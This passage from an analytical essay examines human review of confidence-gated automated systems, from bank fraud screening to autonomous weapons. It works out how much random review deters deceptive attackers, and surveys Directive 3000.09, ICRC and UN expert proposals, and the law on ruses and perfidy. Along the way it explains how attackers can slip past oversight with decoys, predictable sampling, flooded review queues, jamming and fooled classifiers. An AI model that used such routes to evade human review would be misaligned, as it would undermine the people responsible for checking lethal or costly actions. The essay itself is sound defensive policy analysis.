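This is below zero when qd(G + L) is greater than G, so attacking doesn't pay if

q > G / [ d(G + L) ]

With G = 1, L = 9 and d = 0.8, q must exceed 12.5%.

At exactly 12.5%, reviewers stop one attack in ten. An attacker who keeps trying succeeds nine times on average before the first failure, and the loss of 9 from that failure cancels the nine gains. A bank might tolerate nine small frauds, but random review is no substitute for reviewing every lethal action, because nobody should accept nine wrongly bombed buses.

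If the reviewer looks only after the system has acted, the attacker keeps the gain, so the average becomes G − qdL. The required rate is then G/(dL), or 13.9% with the same numbers.

Higher stakes require more review. In the table, a fraudster loses $9,000 whenever a reviewer stops a payment, perhaps because the bank keeps a deposit.

| Gain from one fraudulent payment | Share of payments the bank must review (d = 0.8) |
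|---|---|
| $1,000 | 12.5% |
| $3,000 | 31% |
| $9,000 | 62.5% |
| $36,000 | 100% |

Above $36,000, fraud pays even if the bank reviews every payment, because reviewers miss one fraud in five. The bank could lower the fraudster's gain, G, by capping automatic payments, or raise the fraudster's loss, L, by asking for larger deposits. To deter fraud while reviewing only 5% of payments, it would need L to be more than 24 times G.

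Random review can't deter an enemy who uses cheap, disposable decoys. A $10,000 foam drone might draw a $500,000 interceptor. The attacker loses the drone either way, so if the defender's expense counts as the attacker's benefit, G is $490,000 and L is only $10,000. The formula then gives a required review rate of 122.5%, which is impossible. Fake accounts that cost nothing to open create the same problem for a bank. As L approaches zero, the required rate approaches 1/d, so no rate is enough unless reviewers catch every fake they review.

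The formula also assumes that the attacker knows about the reviews and cares about average results. A government planning one surprise attack may accept a 10% chance of discovery.

When deterrence fails, random checks can still measure what is getting through, because a random sample of live cases includes whatever the attacker has sent. If 1% of the passed cases are hostile, the chance that n checks include at least one is

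1 − 0.99ⁿ

which reaches 95% at n = 299. Reviewers who recognise only 80% of hostile cases need 373 checks for a 95% chance of recognising at least one. If only one passed case in a thousand is hostile, sampling one with the same probability takes about 3,000 checks.

A small attack can escape a reasonable audit. If 18 hostile inputs pass a gate along with 9,500 honest ones, 299 random checks have only a 44% chance of including at least one of the 18. An attacker who sends nothing until the day of the attack will not appear in earlier samples, however large they are.

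The draw also has to be unpredictable. If a bank reviews every tenth payment, a fraudster can count payments and avoid the tenth. The bank should draw after it receives each payment, using secret random numbers, and include payments at every level of confidence. It should probably also hide the confidence score from reviewers, since people tend to rely on a machine's output.

### Too many cases and too little time

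Random checks for measurement add much less work than random checks for deterrence, and many operators probably have enough reviewers only for measurement. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests a day and sends the 500 least confident to people. If 200 requests are irreversible, and low confidence is as common among them as among the rest, reviewing all of them raises the workload to 690 requests a day. Adding 299 random checks for measurement brings it to 989, about twice the original figure. Reviewing 12.5% of the remaining requests instead, to deter attackers, would bring it to about 1,850, nearly four times the original.

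Overworked reviewers also make deterrence harder. If haste reduces their detection rate from 80% to 40%, the required review rate doubles to 25%, which gives them even more to do.

The overload objection has a fairly good answer when irreversible actions are rare. An operator can reserve some reviewers for those actions and for random checks, so an attacker who floods the queue of low-confidence cases can't delay the reviews that matter most. The attacker could request many irreversible actions instead, but the operator can limit requests from each source.

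This answer fails when most actions are lethal. If a headquarters strikes 1,000 targets a day and has ten reviewers on eight-hour shifts, they have less than five minutes for each target. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, they can handle only 240 targets a day. The headquarters could cap its strikes at 240, hire more reviewers, or let the reviews become a formality. A commander who is losing a battle might well choose the last.

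Missile defence is harder still, because review by consequence relies on waiting being safe, and here waiting can kill people. A missile that flies at one kilometre per second and first appears on radar at 60 km arrives in a minute. If the interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach it and a reviewer needs 20 seconds per track, one reviewer can approve only two interceptions in time. In a salvo of ten, the other eight missiles would hit.

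A commander could make the human decision before a raid by approving automatic fire in a small area, for a few hours, with a limited number of shots, and only at tracks faster than any crewed aircraft in the region. An operator would watch and could stop the system. Slower tracks would still go to a person. A foam drone can't fly at one kilometre per second, and if a decoy fast enough to qualify drew a shot, the defender would lose an interceptor but kill nobody.

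Advance approval covers a class of targets, though, and nobody examines the individual track. It would not have saved the British Tornado if the approved class had been "anti-radar missiles", because the Patriot system classified the plane as one. A speed limit avoids this mistake only for very fast missiles. Many cruise missiles fly no faster than an airliner, so the defender has to choose between a review that may come too late and automatic fire that may hit an aircraft. A second source that the enemy doesn't control, such as a coded challenge to the aircraft, would help more than either rule.

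Distance can also make review impossible. The Lieber Institute article lists the ability to operate with poor communications as a military advantage of autonomous weapons. If a human must approve every strike, an enemy can stop such a weapon from striking by jamming the link. Forces that lose many strikes this way will be under pressure to drop the approval rule, so jamming might eventually end a review that the enemy could not avoid by forging a score.

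### What current policy requires

American policy on autonomous weapons is in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense last revised in 2023. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in the Lieber Institute article. That wording doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Under the directive, a weapon should finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask an operator for input. The directive also exempts some supervised systems, including those that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or numerous for people to handle, from an extra review by senior officials.

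The directive addresses deliberate deception, at least in testing. It requires weapons to work as expected against adaptive adversaries who use realistic countermeasures, and Kwik cites it among official documents that raise the problem. The directive sets no confidence threshold and doesn't specify what a system may do without review when its confidence is high.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants stricter, legally binding rules. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and not a bridge carrying troops. The ICRC has also called for limits on how long, where and on what scale armies use such weapons. None of these limits depends on a confidence score. The rule on objects still depends on recognising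 a tank correctly, so it reduces disputes about lawful targets more than it protects against decoys.

The GGE on LAWS, a UN group of government experts, produced a similar list in *Rolling text* (2025), its December draft. The draft recommends limits on target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. It would confine weapons to a defined perimeter and prevent them from significantly changing their own mission without human intervention. It also calls for realistic simulations in testing, and for measures against automation bias. It mentions neither confidence thresholds nor enemy deception, so a test could count as realistic without including a clever enemy.

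The experts adopted a revised text by consensus on 4 September 2026. They were still negotiating the paragraphs on the human role the day before, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria later complained that the group had deleted important paragraphs and accepted last-minute changes from a few delegations, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye said that nobody should read the text as requiring constant, direct human control, according to another United Nations transcript. On that reading, limits set in advance could satisfy the text without anyone reviewing each strike.

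The September text describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the word "capable" makes this definition very broad. A gated weapon that consults people about doubtful targets would still seem to meet the definition, because it can fire alone when its confidence is high. This breadth is useful because it prevents a government from avoiding the rules by adding a confidence threshold.

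On 21 November 2026, a UN conference in Geneva gave the experts two more years to turn these elements into an international instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that governments postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The conference decides by consensus among 128 states. The United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was enough, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. UN officials called the outcome a significant achievement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC (2026), however, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

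The drafters could use those two years to state that a high confidence score never removes the requirement for human review. This rule would impose little burden in most settings. Countries that rely on automatic missile defence would probably demand an exception, and a broad one would weaken the rule.

### Lawful ruses and unlawful ones

Most of the deceptions that gates face in war are legal. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, allows ruses of war, which mislead an enemy without breaking any other rule. Camouflage, decoys and false information are standard examples, so Patton's invented army and a wooden gun both count as ruses.

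Perfidy is different because it abuses the protection that the law gives to certain people. A soldier commits it by pretending to be a civilian, wounded or surrendering, so as to kill an enemy who holds fire. The treaty describes perfidy as "inviting the confidence of an adversary" in such protection, with the intent to betray that confidence. If armies tolerated this, soldiers would stop trusting white flags and ambulances, and people who really needed protection would lose it.

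A classifier complicates the distinction. A pattern that stops a system from detecting a soldier resembles ordinary camouflage. Kwik suggests that the law might treat a pattern differently if it makes the system label the soldier "civilian", even though the practical effect is the same. Any person watching would still see a soldier in uniform, so only the machine would classify the soldier as protected. The soldier may not know which label the pattern produces, because the enemy's system is secret. A pattern that produces the label "Red Cross worker" raises a further question, since the law separately protects the Red Cross emblem.

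An enemy's lawful ruse doesn't relieve the attacker of its duties. If the ruse sends a bomb into a house, the side that dropped the bomb still carried out the attack and had to take feasible precautions against hitting civilians. According to Kwik, those precautions include allowing for what the enemy could foreseeably do. Otherwise an army could field an easily deceived weapon and blame the enemy for every civilian the weapon killed.

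According to the Lieber Institute article, however, the law requires only that commanders make reasonable, good-faith judgements from the information they have or should have. A commander who took sensible precautions and was still fooled by an excellent decoy may not have broken any rule. But researchers have been publishing ways to fool classifiers since 2013, so a commander would find it hard to argue that an attempt was unforeseeable.

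The article discusses uncertainty at length without considering an enemy who manipulates it. It treats the imaginary drone's 10% error rate on buses as a fixed property that testing has revealed. It also cites the rules in Additional Protocol I against attacking when there is doubt about whether a person or object is a lawful target. These rules have the same weakness as the gate when applied to a gated weapon, because M-deception removes the doubt. The separate duty to do everything feasible to verify a target is a better safeguard because it applies to confident attacks as well as doubtful ones. It is also closer to review by consequence.

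The deceiver may also bear responsibility. Kwik proposes that a countermeasure can count as an attack if the deceiver could foresee violent results, and that the deceiver might then take over the main duty to protect civilians. That seems right for the patterned bags at the market. It is less clear for a soldier who uses a pattern only to hide a tank but causes the enemy's weapon to hit a bus instead, since the soldier may know very little about how that weapon chooses its next target. Without an agreed rule, each side could accuse the other of making the attack.
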